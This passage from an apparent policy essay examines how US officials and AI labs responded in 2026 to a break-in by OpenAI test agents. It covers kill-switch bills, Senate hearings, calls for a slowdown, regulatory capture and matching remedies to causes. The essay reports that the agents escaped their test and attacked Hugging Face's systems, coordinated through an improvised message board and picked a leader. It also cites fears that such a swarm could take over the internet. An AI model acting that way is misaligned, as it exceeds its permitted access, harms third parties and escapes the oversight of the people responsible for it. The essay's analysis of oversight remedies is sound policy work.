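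Earlier headlines about "rogue" models could have influenced the bill, and its remedy fits them well. But two days is a short time to write a bill, so its sponsors had probably been working on the idea already and used the break-in to get attention for it.

One of the sponsors was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In 2023 he had co-sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own, as Skynet does in *The Terminator*. Lieu later wrote in a post that OpenAI's agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Higgins quotes the post and calls it panicked.

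Lieu's post has some basis, since METR found an agent that handed out assignments and others willing to ruin their own chances. But "kamikaze" suggests a pilot who dies in order to kill, and these agents were risking a failed test. The post's ID number dates it to about 17 September, five days after Amodei wrote of agents "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". Lieu may have got the image from him, from METR's report or from the press. He used it eight weeks after the bill, so it can't explain why he chose a kill switch.

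Other members of Congress focused more on the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August asking the two companies to explain how their agents had got out, and called for hearings. In September, senators from both parties questioned OpenAI. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described their questions as a sign of growing concern in Washington about AI eluding human control.

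Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support this. His criticism amounts to comparing OpenAI with Cyberdyne, although he did not mention the film.

The subcommittee he chairs held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title is the best evidence from 2026 that officials got the word "rogue" from the press. Headlines had been using it since July, but OpenAI's own statement had not. This isn't proof, because researchers had talked about rogue AI for years.

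The language of danger did not determine which remedies people sought, however. Hawley proposed liability, a remedy for careless makers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his proposal in lay terms as "if you break it, you pay for it". Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group sought only a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

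Toh (2026) similarly used "rogue" in the title of a Brennan Center article, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, but asked Congress to look at systemic failures, with regulation in mind. Politicians and campaigners can evidently use a word from one frame while proposing a remedy from another.

### The calls to slow down

Before the break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for a way to slow AI development. In June, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported on a memo in which Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

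The calls grew louder afterwards. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. According to Semafor, Altman said the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with slowing down and was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom".

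In early September Pachocki published an essay on the dangers of AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that developers need powerful AI for defence, but that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd given the stakes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the fullest appeal on 12 September. He gave two reasons. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the break-in had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

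1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

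*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) presented the call for a slowdown as coming from both companies, since Altman quickly supported it.

Amodei names the break-in, so its influence here is documented, but the influence of the coverage is not. He cites METR's investigation, and as head of a rival laboratory he did not need newspapers to learn what the agents had done. The June statements also show that the break-in strengthened an existing position. Journalists were making the same connection between science fiction and a pause. In August, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that the agents' escape "sounds like a science fiction plot line".

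The administration still opposed a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. He presented a foreign rival as the problem and speed as the remedy. Senators at the September hearing split over the same point, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said it would be difficult to get anything done soon. Months of frightening news had at least helped put AI on Washington's agenda, but had not produced agreement on a remedy.

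| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason on record | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early access | The hacking ability of advanced models | That coverage of Mythos moved officials, and not just Anthropic's briefings |
| 12 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | National security, without details | That a way round the filters was the reason |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | The break-in | That headlines about "rogue" models shaped the remedy |
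| 12 September | Amodei's appeal | Faster progress and the break-in | That he also wanted to protect Anthropic's lead |
| 30 September | Senate hearing | The break-in | That the press supplied the word "rogue" |

### Whether companies use fear to write the rules

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules to serve its own interests. Fear could make this easier, because frightened legislators want rules quickly and the companies already have a draft ready. Rules can also protect large companies because the cost of compliance is a greater burden on small ones. A safety audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million.

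Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, made this charge after Amodei's essay, calling the plan "a cartel by another name" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The plan's weakness is that companies that agree to produce less may be breaking competition law, and Amodei asked the government to mediate or issue waivers. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulations and an exemption from competition law together, "all of my alarm bells go off".

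Gomez competes with these companies and Ferguson serves an administration that opposes regulating AI, though neither fact makes them wrong. Karpf, who has no such stake, agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordination would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

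ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, also asked what the companies had to gain. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporter that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as the use of AI in war. Many Republicans in Congress went further and dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). That view also affects policy, because someone who thinks the warnings are advertising has little reason to regulate the danger they describe.

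In reply, Anthropic says it has been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI points out that it paused the training of its most advanced models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, doesn't expect to need a waiver, because airlines already share safety information legally. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, which suggests they didn't think the warnings were good for business. But the same article noted that in February Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development.

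The details of the proposals are better evidence of their likely effects than anyone's motives are. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs, would require independent audits only of the top laboratories. A start-up would pay nothing until it became one of them, so the bill is a poor way to keep start-ups out.

OpenAI's proposal from June is more suspicious. It would copy recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop the states from making their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The thresholds in the California and New York rules were too high to cover the break-in a month later. If Congress had copied those thresholds unchanged, no state could have lowered them.

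Capture in this sense can happen even when a company is right about the danger, because it can still propose the rules that suit it best. So far, companies have tried to shape the rules but have not often succeeded. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Instead, it received an order on a Friday evening that took two of its products off the market.

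### Which remedy suits which danger

Each frame makes a different remedy look obvious. The causes of the break-in are now fairly well known, so readers can check each remedy against them.

| Problem in the frame | Remedy it suggests | Example from 2026 | Likely effect on the July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misuse a model | Limits on access, filters, prosecution | The June order and the export controls | Very little, since the main model was never for release |
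| A system escapes control | Isolation, monitoring, off switches, pauses | AI Kill Switch Act, Amodei's appeal | Large for monitoring, small for a switch |
| A careless company | Liability, audits, investigations | Hawley's proposal, the California lawsuit | Indirect, through stronger reasons to take care |
| China may win | Speed | The administration's refusal to pause | None, or more haste |

A government kill switch would have been of little use during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. When an alarm finally went off, OpenAI began to stop the tests without an order. Its monitoring software, which it had left off, would probably have helped more, though requiring such software makes a less dramatic headline than a kill switch. A switch would matter more against a company that knew about a danger and refused to act.

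A pause in training would not have been enough either, because a company can still test its existing models badly during a pause. Outside evaluators with permanent access look more useful, since OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs in late May. An evaluator might have asked about the improvised message board.

Liability is a weak deterrent when the damage is either very small or catastrophic. Amodei called the economic damage from the break-in minimal, so a rule that OpenAI must pay for what it broke would have cost it little, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale he fears. For damage between these extremes, liability would give companies a good reason to spend money on containment. Unlike a licence, it doesn't require officials to decide in advance which models are dangerous.

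None of these remedies depends on who owns the developer. A nonprofit can also leave its monitoring off, and Hawley's rule would make it pay for the damage too.
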